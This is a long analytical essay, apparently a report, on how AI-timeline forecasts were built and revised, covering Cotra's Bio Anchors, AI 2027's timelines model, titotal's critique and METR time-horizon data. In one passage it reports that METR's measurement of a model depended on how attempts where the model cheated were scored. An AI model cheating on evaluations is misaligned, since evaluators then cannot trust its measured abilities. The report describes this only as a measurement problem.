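Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress started from work by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The requirement fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower, and chose the halving times in the table by judgement.

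The 2020 price of computation was also a measurement, at roughly a dollar per 10¹⁷ FLOPs. It had recently been halving every three to four years, but Cotra assumed it would halve every 2.5 years because she had heard good things about forthcoming chips and expected a return to the faster long-term trend.

Cotra extrapolated the recent growth in the cost of the largest training runs to estimate that a single run would cost $1 billion in 2025. She then assumed that spending would double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of national GDP. The slower growth after 2025 and the limit were both judgements.

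A simplified calculation for the medium-horizon anchor shows how these pieces produce a date. By 2043, algorithms would have improved by the full factor of 1,000, reducing the requirement to 3 × 10³¹ FLOPs. The price would have halved about nine times, so a dollar would buy roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and the training run would cost about $500 billion. Spending would have doubled nine times from $1 billion, also reaching about $500 billion. Someone could therefore afford the system in about 2043. This ignores Cotra's limit on spending, which would only just have taken effect. Her full model did this for a range of values under every anchor and combined the results, giving a median of 2052.

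Every step after the inputs is arithmetic, so in that sense the model is a formal derivation. But of the inputs, Cotra took only the 2020 price of computation and a few facts about the brain more or less directly from measurements.

### The input Cotra had studied least

Cotra wrote, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and added that she had spent less time on this than on any other main component of the model. She gave two reasons for expecting slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had measured. Researchers can work directly on a well-defined test such as classifying images, but nobody could test improvements on a transformative system that did not exist. Such a system might also need separate advances in several areas, such as vision, language and movement. She said that there was "massive room for judgment" about how far to adjust the figures, and that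 some readers would want to adjust them the other way.

Those readers turned out to be right. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander reports that algorithms improved by a factor of about 3.0 a year, whereas Cotra assumed about 1.3. Hernandez and Brown's measurement, without her adjustment, gives about 1.7. The adjustment made the estimate worse, but most of the error came from the measurement she started with.

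Alexander explains that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet had become easy by 2019, while companies building the most advanced AI work on tasks with much more room for improvement. The researcher Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra, described a similar effect in chess. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation, which makes software progress look modest beside hardware progress. But no practical amount of extra computation would bring the 1995 program up to the 2015 standard, and by that measure software matters far more.

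### How a growth rate changes the date

Forecasters often combine growth in computation and improvement in algorithms into a single quantity, effective compute. Davidson, in later work for Open Philanthropy, defines it as physical computation multiplied by software efficiency, so one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software.

Suppose effective compute has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude from its 2020 level, which is roughly the distance Alexander describes. If it grows by a factor *g* each year, the time this takes is

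years = 12 / log₁₀(*g*)

| Growth in effective compute per year | Years needed | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6x | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7x | 12 | 2032 |

The inputs Cotra chose for the years after 2025 imply growth of about 2.5x a year, if better algorithms halve the computation needed for training every 2.5 years. Replacing only her figure for algorithms with 3.0x a year raises total growth to about 5.6x a year and brings the date forward from 2050 to 2036. An error in the growth rate has a large effect because it compounds every year, while an error in the training requirement applies only once. If training needs 1,000 times more computation than expected, the date is delayed by about seven and a half years at 2.5x a year, and by less than three at 10.7x.

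Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives 3.6x as the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected, and 10.7x as the growth that Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in data from 2020 to 2025. It also gives 3.6x as Epoch's estimate for physical computation alone, so the first figure needs some care. John Crox, who made the comparison for Davidson's model in 2025, gives about 2.5x for the original model and about 12x for the updated one. On either set, the forecasts assumed much less than half the growth that occurred.

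Davidson's 2023 model added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, he got about 2030. Alexander concludes that correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought Cotra's forecast "very close" to the dates forecasters now favour.

That may be too generous, for two reasons. First, besides changing the growth rates, Crox took into account that AI could already do useful work on perhaps 1 to 10% of the tasks in AI research, which altered the model's estimate of how much computation AGI would need. Second, Cotra limited the total improvement in algorithms as well as its speed. At 3.0x a year, a thousandfold improvement takes a little over six years. In the simplified calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, faster progress up to the same limit leaves the date at 2043,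 because the slower progress would have reached the limit by then. Removing the limit as well brings the date forward to 2032. Someone correcting Cotra's model in 2020 would have had to correct both judgements.

It is also too early to say that 2030 is right. The growth rates can be compared with data, but transformative AI has not arrived, so the strongest support for Crox's date is that it agrees with many current forecasts, which could also be wrong. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, and attributed the change mainly to further thought and conversations with other people, not to events.

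### Does computation determine the date at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk who founded the forum LessWrong, attacked the method itself in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He wrote the essay in December 2021, before anyone knew how the growth rates would turn out. Alexander's review quotes it at length.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that nobody knows how the brain turns computation into intelligence or how the first human-level AI will, and that there is no reason to expect the two to need similar amounts of computation. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year computers can draw 20 watts. He thought comparing computation seemed more reasonable only because people know less about it.

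In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power, extrapolated the growth of computers and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 2008 computers reached the power he had projected, but human-level AI did not follow. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec had already moved his prediction to 2040 by 1999. Cotra could reply that Moravec had overlooked the computation needed for training, but Yudkowsky took the failure as evidence that people who make such estimates do not know which quantities matter.

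Alexander illustrates the worry with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict spaceflight. The scientist notices that the Moon travels through space and that ships are getting longer, and calculates when a ship will be as big as the Moon. With a suitable doubling time, the answer is 2052. The trend in ship size might be accurate, but spaceflight required rockets.

Cotra's defenders answered that computation is a better guide than the length of a ship, because more computation can make up for less understanding. With enough of it, researchers could in principle rerun evolution until it produced intelligence, and better ideas would reduce the computation needed. Yudkowsky thought this greatly understated the importance of new ideas. He argued that if algorithms simply became twice as efficient every two or three years, researchers should have been able to match a 2021 system using methods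 from before modern deep learning and about 50 times the computation, which he did not believe they could do. He expected human-level AI to come from a method that nobody yet knew, probably well before 2050, but declined to give a probability distribution.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied that he would also take an analysis based on electricity use seriously if AI performance improved reliably as power use rose, and if AI had begun to match insects when using about as much power as they do. He thought AI performance had shown this kind of relationship with computation. He added that deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs in AI for nearly a decade, so it seemed wrong to be confident that another approach would replace it by 2040.

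Karnofsky used the model to set rough bounds, not to identify the most likely year. He accepted that nobody would build transformative AI exactly as the model describes, and that it ignores obstacles such as a shortage of suitable training data. But on Cotra's figures, developers would be able to afford some of the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing by 2060, so he would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by then. On most subjects he would translate mild surprise into a probability of 60 to 65%. Here he reduced it to 50%, because he felt that people making such a striking claim had a burden of proof. He drew on the model for reasons, but reached the 50% by judgement rather than calculating it from the model.

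Even an upper bound needs a further judgement before it affects the date. Suppose someone knows only that the requirement lies within the next 20 orders of magnitude. If she spreads her probability evenly, each order gets 5%, or 2.5% if the bound is 40 orders away. One commenter on Karnofsky's reply objected that there was no reason to spread it evenly. The fact that evolution could do the job with 10⁴³ FLOPs, a figure close to Cotra's, might be very weak evidence about whether a different method could do it with 10³⁰.

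Yudkowsky also suspected that convention had influenced Cotra's answer. He cited "Platt's Law", a half-serious rule that forecasts always put human-level AI about 30 years away. Cotra's median was 32 years away. Four of her six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050, even though their requirements differed enormously, and the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2052. Such agreement usually makes separate methods more credible, but it could also mean that forecasters were choosing inputs that gave respectable answers. The historical evidence for Platt's Law is mixed. The researcher Matthew Barnett fitted a line to past predictions and found that it did not match the rule well, though the match improved when he left out predictions for dates after 2100. Even if the rule held, it would give no reason to think that Cotra adjusted her inputs in this way.

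In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander mostly sides with Cotra on the method. AI continued to improve as companies used more computation, and the new approach that Yudkowsky expected had not appeared by 2026. Companies also improved AI by letting it compute for longer when answering, but Alexander considers this too small a change to vindicate Yudkowsky. He does credit Yudkowsky with predicting the direction of Cotra's error. Yudkowsky had argued that AI would arrive before Cotra's date, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because somebody found something better, and quick success for deep learning now looks likely.

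The evidence since 2020 therefore supports one of the model's assumptions, that AI improves fairly regularly with more effective compute. Later forecasters kept this assumption. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, both Davidson's model and one from Epoch AI used Cotra's method to estimate the computation that AGI would require. There is much less evidence on whether brains, genomes and evolution are a good guide to how much compute a transformative system will need, and nobody can check that until one exists.

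### A complicated model with one important input

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made another criticism, which applies whether or not the biological comparisons are sound. He argued that Bio Anchors amounted mainly to the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computation, would continue. If it continues for long enough, somebody will be able to afford even as much computation as evolution used. He added that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress deserved little trust, because she admitted that she had hardly studied the subject and had relied mainly on one paper about image classifiers.

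Alexander doesn't accept the point about Moore's law. He argues that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no asteroid will hit the Earth first, and that working out what follows from them is still useful. But he thinks nostalgebraist was right that the result could depend on one or two rough guesses, even though nostalgebraist's main example was the wrong one.

Alexander's earlier test shows how easy it was to miss this. In *Biological Anchors* he changed several inputs of Cotra's spreadsheet at once. He gave more weight to the human lifetime and less to long horizons, lowered the limit on spending from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, and reduced economic growth from 3% to 2%. He also made algorithms improve faster and prices fall more slowly. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes "don't really do much". But some of them made the date earlier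 and others later, so they partly cancelled out. And the fastest algorithmic progress he tried halved the compute needed every 18 months, which is only about 1.6x a year, so his test couldn't show the effect of faster progress.

Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the research organisation Apollo Research, identified a related fault before the data came in. He thought the model was overconfident because Cotra had used probability distributions for the computation required but fixed numbers for the speed of algorithmic progress and the fall in prices. With two more years of evidence than Cotra had, he also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. The model put the chance of transformative AI by 2030 at less than 10%, and it would have given more probability to early dates if Cotra had allowed for a wide range of speeds.

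Cotra's judgements were more accurate when she extended a trend. She came close on both spending and the price of computation, and according to Alexander she more or less predicted the huge investment in data centres. Many forecasters would have considered her spending figures absurd. In 2022, superforecasters expected the largest training run to cost only about $100 million even in 2030, a tenth of her figure for 2025.

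### Did the intuition come first?

If changing a few inputs can move the answer from 2050 to 2030, people may choose the inputs that give the date they already believe. This concern came up in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, where Yudkowsky (December 2025) argued that Open Philanthropy had reached bad forecasts by invalid reasoning and had let those forecasts control its funding, and invited readers to prove him wrong.

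Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, considered his own work a continuation of Cotra's. He recalled going through her spreadsheet, changing each parameter to the value he thought right, and getting a median of around 2030. A critic replied that if the same method could give either 2030 or 2050, Kokotajlo might as well "admit that the intuition comes first" and that he was looking for parameters to fit it.

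Kokotajlo didn't think that had happened. As he remembered it, playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he said it was hard to be sure which had caused which. He readily agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions. He described a model as a tool for expressing, refining and sometimes changing intuitions, which he said were still central to his forecasts.

Kokotajlo's account is plausible, because people can use a model to find consequences of their beliefs that they hadn't noticed. Someone may have a definite view about how fast algorithms are improving but only a vague feeling about when transformative AI will arrive. After doing the calculation, she might reasonably keep the first view and change the second. But she could also see an answer of 2030, decide it was too early, and lower her estimate of the rate of progress until the date seemed right. Both processes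 can produce the same spreadsheet, and Kokotajlo's memory of what he did several years earlier is weak evidence of which one he followed.

Kokotajlo had earlier praised the model for assuming very little. For example, people who believed a shortage of data would hold AI back could still use it by entering a higher requirement or slower progress. That flexibility is useful for comparing views, but it also means the model rules out very few dates until someone chooses the inputs.

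Separate inputs can be checked sooner than a single date, even if intuition influenced them. Cotra published her figures for algorithms, prices and spending separately, so Crox could compare each with what had happened and find that algorithms accounted for most of the error. If Cotra had published only the date 2052, there would have been nothing to check until transformative AI arrived or 2052 passed without it.

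## Did the mathematics in AI 2027's timelines forecast add anything to its authors' guesses?

In April 2025, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which companies automate AI research and build superintelligent AI during 2027. Almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks. The group also published research appendices and the code for a simulation. The appendix on timelines, *Timelines Forecast* by Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), estimates when a company will first have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

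Cotra had used the brain to estimate how much computation advanced AI would need. Lifland and Jurkovic extended a trend in what AI could already do, as measured by METR's time horizon, so they did not need a biological comparison. But they still had to decide how far the trend needed to go and what shape it would take.

According to AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the story's timing followed the median forecast Kokotajlo held when the team began writing. The appendix could still have tested that date or changed the authors' minds about it.

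### From 15 minutes to ten years

The simpler of the appendix's two methods starts from METR's measurement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, which succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this horizon, the length of task that leading models could complete with 80% success, was doubling every 4.5 months. In METR's data, it had doubled every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, but every 3.5 months from 2024 onwards. They chose a figure in between because the longer trend was more robust but the recent one was faster.

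Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed about the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of working time. Lifland thought six months would be enough on the work engineers actually do, but he raised this to ten years on METR's scale to allow for the limitations of its tasks and its human comparisons. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years.

They also had to choose a curve. Lifland gave a 45% probability to a constant doubling time, and Jurkovic gave it 50%. Lifland gave another 45%, and Jurkovic 40%, to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Both gave the remaining 10% to doublings that get slower. They thought acceleration was plausible because progress had recently sped up, and because going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

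With a constant doubling time, *n* doublings take 4.5*n* months. On the accelerating curve, they take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The table applies both formulas to the two men's requirements, counting from March 2025 and leaving out the simulation's other adjustments.

| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
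|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months (late 2028) | 29 months (August 2027) |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months (spring 2031) | 37 months (spring 2028) |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times Jurkovic's. That difference adds more than two years to the forecast if the doubling time is constant, but less than eight months on the accelerating curve. Switching curves changes Lifland's date by three years.

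The full simulation runs thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from ranges. It adds a few months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and it speeds up progress as AI begins to help with research. Both forecasters got a median of 2027 from this method. After considering influences outside their models, such as geopolitics, Lifland put his median at 2030 and Jurkovic at 2028.

### Infinity after 45 months

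In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, published a critique of the model and its code. He used the formula above to show that the total time can never exceed 45 months, because 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. This limit is the first doubling time, 4.5 months, divided by the fraction by which each doubling shortens, 0.1. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon by December 2028. The starting horizon doesn't affect that date, which would be the same for an AI that could do only a nanosecond's work in March 2025 as for one that could do 15 minutes' work.

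A Reddit user had run a similar test on the simulation, cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date stayed in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The change added 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a constant doubling time of 4.5 months.

Lifland answered that anyone who greatly lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability of the accelerating curve, because the arguments for acceleration are stronger at long horizons. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond example. As titotal acknowledged, a curve can be useful over a limited range even if it gives absurd results outside it. But the curve's approach to infinity also affects the range the forecasters cared about, which is why the last six doublings, from a month and a half to ten years, take less than eight months in total.

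Whether horizons should become infinite is disputed. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later version of the forecast, argues that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the trend should eventually reach infinity. The original appendix expressed less certainty about this. METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it does better than a person, and people also fail more often at longer tasks, so an AI could outperform everyone at every task and still have a finite horizon. titotal found an infinite horizon unreasonable because it would literally mean completing tasks that take a person forever.

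Even if the argument for infinity is right, it doesn't establish how quickly the doublings should shorten. In every accelerating run of the April simulation, Lifland and Jurkovic made each doubling a fixed 10% shorter than the last, and Lifland added a range in May.

### Different curves through the same points

titotal then asked whether METR's data could identify the right curve. He fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to the 11 data points. One was the curve from the appendix, with each doubling 8.4% shorter than the last. The other sped up more gradually. The two fitted almost equally well, but the first reached an infinite horizon by about 2030, when the second had reached only a few months.

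Titotal went on to draw six curves, each with a plausible argument for continuing or ignoring part of the data. Their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from mid-2026 to never. METR itself had fitted only a plain exponential, which titotal thought was wise with so few data points.

Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that their choice of accelerating curve was "fairly arbitrary", but found titotal's gradual alternative less plausible. They also said that someone who accepted the rest of the model, but was very confident that there was no built-in acceleration, should still give more than a 10% chance to a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. An early date was therefore possible without the accelerating curve, but its probability depended heavily on the choice of curve, and the data could not determine which curve was right.

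The data were more useful for testing the model's assumption that AI speeds up AI research more and more as it improves, which applies even in the runs labelled "exponential". titotal ran this part of the model backwards and found that it implied progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that they had not had time to examine this objection closely, and that the later version had changed this part.

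The same part also contained a programming error, described in a note added to the appendix in December 2025. If AI multiplied the speed of research by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 at the end, the code should have given a multiplier of 1.87 halfway through, but it gave 3.06. The error moved the median by about nine months.

### A benchmark that was not in the simulation

Lifland gave more weight to the second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks for AI. The best AI system had scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores to estimate when one would reach 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve in eight hours, and got a date in 2026.

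When titotal read the code, he found this curve played no part in the simulation. Each forecaster had entered a range of dates directly. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland told titotal that the fitted curve had informed these ranges. titotal first called the presentation a falsehood because he thought the appendix had left the ranges out. He corrected himself and apologised, since the ranges were in a table in the section on RE-Bench, but he still thought readers would think the fitted curve had supplied the dates.

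The fit depended on a judgement too, because Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed that scores would level off at around 2.0. When titotal fitted the maximum by computer instead, it came out only slightly above the scores AI had already reached. With a maximum of 1.4, AI would never score 1.5. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that a fit with such a low maximum should be given no weight, because they knew of solutions that scored 1.0 and had reason to think higher scores were possible. They were right to reject that fit. But if background knowledge has to set the curve's most important feature, the past scores determine less of the curve than it appears from the graph.

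After RE-Bench, the method estimates how long AI will take to close the remaining gaps between doing well on a benchmark and doing an engineer's job. One gap is learning to work without tests that show whether the code is right. Lifland started with a guess of 1 to 18 months for losing one kind of feedback, multiplied it by 2 to 10 because real tasks are harder to check, and then took 10% to 50% of the result because AI would already have made part of the progress. He used a language model to combine the ranges. The result, 0.8 to 45 months, seemed "roughly right" to him, so he used it, with a median of 6 months. Jurkovic's median was 3 months, which he called mostly an intuitive guess. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that supplied its own inputs, had a median of about 18 months.

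Because of these differences, the same method gave 2027 with Jurkovic's inputs, 2028 with Lifland's and 2032 with FutureSearch's. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch's forecasters explain that they then added about a year, mainly because governments might intervene and AI companies might stumble or have other priorities.

A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objects to the whole approach because people are bad at judging which abilities a job requires and tend to discover more gaps once AI has closed the ones they listed. *Comments on AI 2027* replies that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real goal, although people once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess. Lifland had added five and a half months to allow for undiscovered gaps, but it is hard to see what evidence could show whether that was enough.

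### What the authors conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal and paid him a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They dropped one argument for acceleration and agreed that they should have explained more clearly that the "exponential" runs also accelerate. They also apologised for a graph that members of the team had shared on social media. The caption gave 15% as the amount by which each doubling got easier, but the simulation used 10%. Lifland compared the graph with real runs of the model and agreed that it was not representative.

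The forecasters rejected the claim that their model was worthless. They said they would have liked more empirical checks, but nobody could yet check every important factor against data, and leaving a factor out would also be a guess about its effect. They defended adjusting inputs by intuition when they knew something the data did not show. They considered theirs the "least bad" model of AI timelines, and thought that publishing it let other people see their reasoning, criticise it and build on it. The critique by titotal is good evidence for this, since he could not have found a coding or modelling mistake in an unexplained hunch.

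titotal answered the "least bad" defence in advance. He had no objection to rough models as an intellectual exercise, but he objected to people treating one as rigorous research and making decisions about their lives because of it. The best available forecast may still be too poor for that purpose. Someone who has to decide anyway needs to know how poor it is, which makes the labelling important.

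Lifland conceded that the appendix lacked a prominent statement of how much it relied on choices of parameters, and that it plausibly should have included one. He had perhaps assumed that this was obvious about any such forecast, and pointed out that the appendix showed three sets of results with different inputs. He hesitated to add a disclaimer because some readers might then dismiss the forecast as useless, though he admitted that this could be motivated reasoning. In December 2025 he and his colleagues added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

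One reader of the exchange thought this changed the kind of evidence the forecast provided. If people with a good record find an early date plausible and can produce curves to match, that is some evidence, but it is very different from discovering that a simple trend leads to that date. Another reader saw the appendix as a check that the story did not require a wild break with existing trends. The first reader replied that almost any story could pass such a check with so many curves to choose from.

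Lifland admitted that he had probably fitted some parameters to his existing beliefs unintentionally, and agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the model. But he said the modelling had also changed his mind and Kokotajlo's. His own forecast had become earlier and then somewhat later, and Kokotajlo had moved his to 2028 in significant part because of the model. If so, the mathematics did more than illustrate opinions they already held. It is harder to say whether it improved those opinions, because some of the changes came from correcting the model's own mistakes. The largest change in Lifland's May 2025 version was to account properly for diminishing returns to software research, which by itself delayed the median by 13 months in the simpler method.

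### Fifty curves drawn by hand

The same reader remarked that someone who picks a sensitive function and then the parameters that feel right might as well draw the graph by hand. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight drew the graph by hand in *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027* (2025).

dynomight thinks that a formal model is most useful when people understand the rules that govern something but cannot work out the consequences in their heads. Climate is a good example, because scientists understand the main processes and a computer can follow their interactions. The number of countries with nuclear weapons is a bad one. A simulation of every government's choices could easily go wrong, so dynomight would put more trust in a talented forecaster who started from the historical rate and adjusted it. AI progress might justify a simulation if it had separate parts for investment, computing power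 and algorithms. But the simpler AI 2027 method mostly forecasts how fast one line on a graph will rise, and contains little firm knowledge except that it will probably go up.

So dynomight plotted METR's data, drew 50 curves that seemed plausible continuations, and counted how many had crossed each threshold by each date.

| Date of reaching the horizon (at 80% success) | One month | One year | Ten years |
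|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2028.7 | 2029.5 | 2029.2 |
| Median | 2032.3 | 2034.8 | 2037.7 |
| 90th percentile | 2039.3 | 2041.4 | 2045.0 |
| Share of curves that get there before 2050 | 94% | 88% | 54% |

In the table, the 10th percentile date for a ten-year horizon is earlier than the 10th percentile date for a one-year horizon, although every curve has to pass one year before it reaches ten. This can happen only if the percentiles leave out the curves that never reach the threshold. If all 50 curves were counted, the median date for a ten-year horizon would be after 2045, not in 2037.

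Drawing curves makes it obvious that a person chose them, and readers don't have to argue about equations that may not matter. dynomight thought the mathematics made AI 2027 look weaker than it was, because critics could attack the formulas without giving any reason to expect AI progress to slow down. But a drawing doesn't show why the curve has that shape. In a discussion of *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, one reader suggested starting with the drawn curves and asking what would have to happen to produce each one. That would bring back some parts of the model, but only where they helped explain a curve.

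### How solid are the measurements?

The simulation and the scribbles both start from METR's data. METR fits a curve that relates each AI's success rate to the time skilled people need for a task, and takes the AI's horizon from that curve.

METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, found that the horizon at 50% success had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The horizon would have to double 3.8 times to reach 167 hours, a month of working time, which would take about 11 months at the faster rate and almost 25 at the slower one. METR found in 2025 that requiring 80% reliability made the horizon about five times shorter, which would add another 7 months at the faster rate or 15 at the slower one.

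A forecaster therefore has to judge whether the speed-up since 2024 will last. Kokotajlo suspected in December 2025 that it came from companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, and that they could not keep expanding it at the same pace. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* says the acceleration may be partly a product of how people measure AI. It argues that Epoch's capabilities index shows a similar acceleration but may have the same fault, so the agreement between the two measures might not confirm either.

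The measurements also depend on a limited number of tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR had to add longer ones as AI improved. *How to game the METR plot* points out that frontier progress in 2025 fell between one and four hours, a range that contained only 14 tasks. Kokotajlo mentions two further problems. METR tended to use more skilled people for the longer tasks. And because of the way METR fits its curve, an AI that improves on some tasks can end up with a shorter measured horizon.

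The most extreme example is METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its 50% horizon was 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. The gap is about 4.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress even at the faster rate. A correction to METR's method in March 2026 reduced recent results by up to 20%, equivalent to about a month of progress. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists research notes on how such modelling assumptions affect the results.

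The data are still useful despite these problems. AI systems could manage tasks of a few minutes in 2023 and many hours in 2026, which is an enormous improvement under any reasonable scoring method. But the data are much stronger evidence that horizons have grown quickly than that the growth follows any one of the curves forecasters want to extend.

### Which changes came from data?

The AI Futures Project replaced its timelines model in December 2025. The new model forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that a company would give up all its human software engineers to keep. It also simulates how quickly AI could take over the rest of AI research. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the new model's parameters come from data and the rest are "intuitive guesses".

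The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. In a comparison using Lifland's median inputs and the accelerating curve, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding, including a correction for diminishing returns. About a year came from expecting computing power and staff to grow more slowly, and another from accounting for the computing power that experiments need as well as the people to run them. Other parameter changes added the last year. Only about 0.6 of a year came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than the old model's median inputs predicted.

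The forecast moved five years mainly because its authors rethought the model, so the original derivation was not reliable. But the breakdown of the change shows what they changed their minds about. For example, an outsider can agree that experiments need computing power but reject the forecast of slower growth in staff.

Kokotajlo's reaction is the best evidence that the mathematics could change a forecaster's mind. He felt that automated coding could not be more than five years away, but the model implied that it could be, so he decided that his intuitions were probably wrong and mostly followed the model. Lifland instead adjusted the result, moving the median his parameters gave from late 2030 to 2032 to allow for undiscovered mistakes and possible shortages of training data. He recalled that he had also moved the original model's result from December 2028 to 2030, and in December 2025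 he thought that 2030 looked more accurate.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Data played a larger part this time. Kokotajlo and colleagues added METR's new results and shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. He was revising his judgement about what the horizon meant, and no measurement determined the size of the cut. The announcement lists no such change for Lifland, whose date moved at least as far, so the other updates were probably enough to move the forecasts substantially.

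A simpler model from the same period suggests that much of the detail may be unnecessary. According to METR, its researcher Thomas Kwa reduced the AI Futures model to eight parameters and forecast 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

### Three methods with one answer

In August 2026 the group added two ways to estimate when coding would be fully automated, because it was unhappy with relying on time horizons alone. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which Lifland and colleagues prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the amount above 1 grows exponentially:

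months to automated coding = doubling time × log₂[(final uplift − 1)/(present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that automated coding would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that would take about 21 months.

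Estimates of the present uplift vary widely. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An Anthropic survey of its own staff gave an average of 4, which Lifland and colleagues thought was probably too high. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, a present uplift of 1.04 gives a wait of 44 months, and an uplift of 4 gives 13 months. His figure of 2 is a sensible compromise, but he chose it by judgement.

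The revenue method has a similar step. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected growth to slow and used a median of five- to sevenfold growth a year.

Kokotajlo was struck that his estimates from time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date, since he had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head. He became slightly more confident, and moved his forecast a month earlier because of how closely events had followed the AI 2027 story. The agreement deserves some weight, but less than if three unconnected teams had produced it, because one person chose all the inputs and the estimates took growth in computing power and the effects of automation from the same underlying model. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried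 not to look at the results while choosing inputs. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before he set his own uplift parameters.

The extra methods also didn't bring Kokotajlo and Lifland into agreement, as one reader of the August update pointed out. In a comparison of their views published by the AI Futures Project, Lifland lists the parameters on which they differ, including how much of a company's coding work an AI must be able to do to count as an automated coder. He guesses that their largest difference outside the parameters is "a pure vibes-level difference". Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents is leading to automated coding in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland feels it will take longer.

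## What does writing down a probability do for a judgement?

Lifland and Kokotajlo could trace much of their disagreement to particular inputs because each had written his inputs down as numbers. They could have done this even if every number had been a guess. Defenders of explicit probabilities argue that numbers make an author's meaning clearer, reveal contradictions, preserve information that would be lost in words and lead to better decisions. The evidence for these benefits varies, and some of it applies much better to elections and coups than to a catastrophe caused by AI.

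### A "serious possibility"

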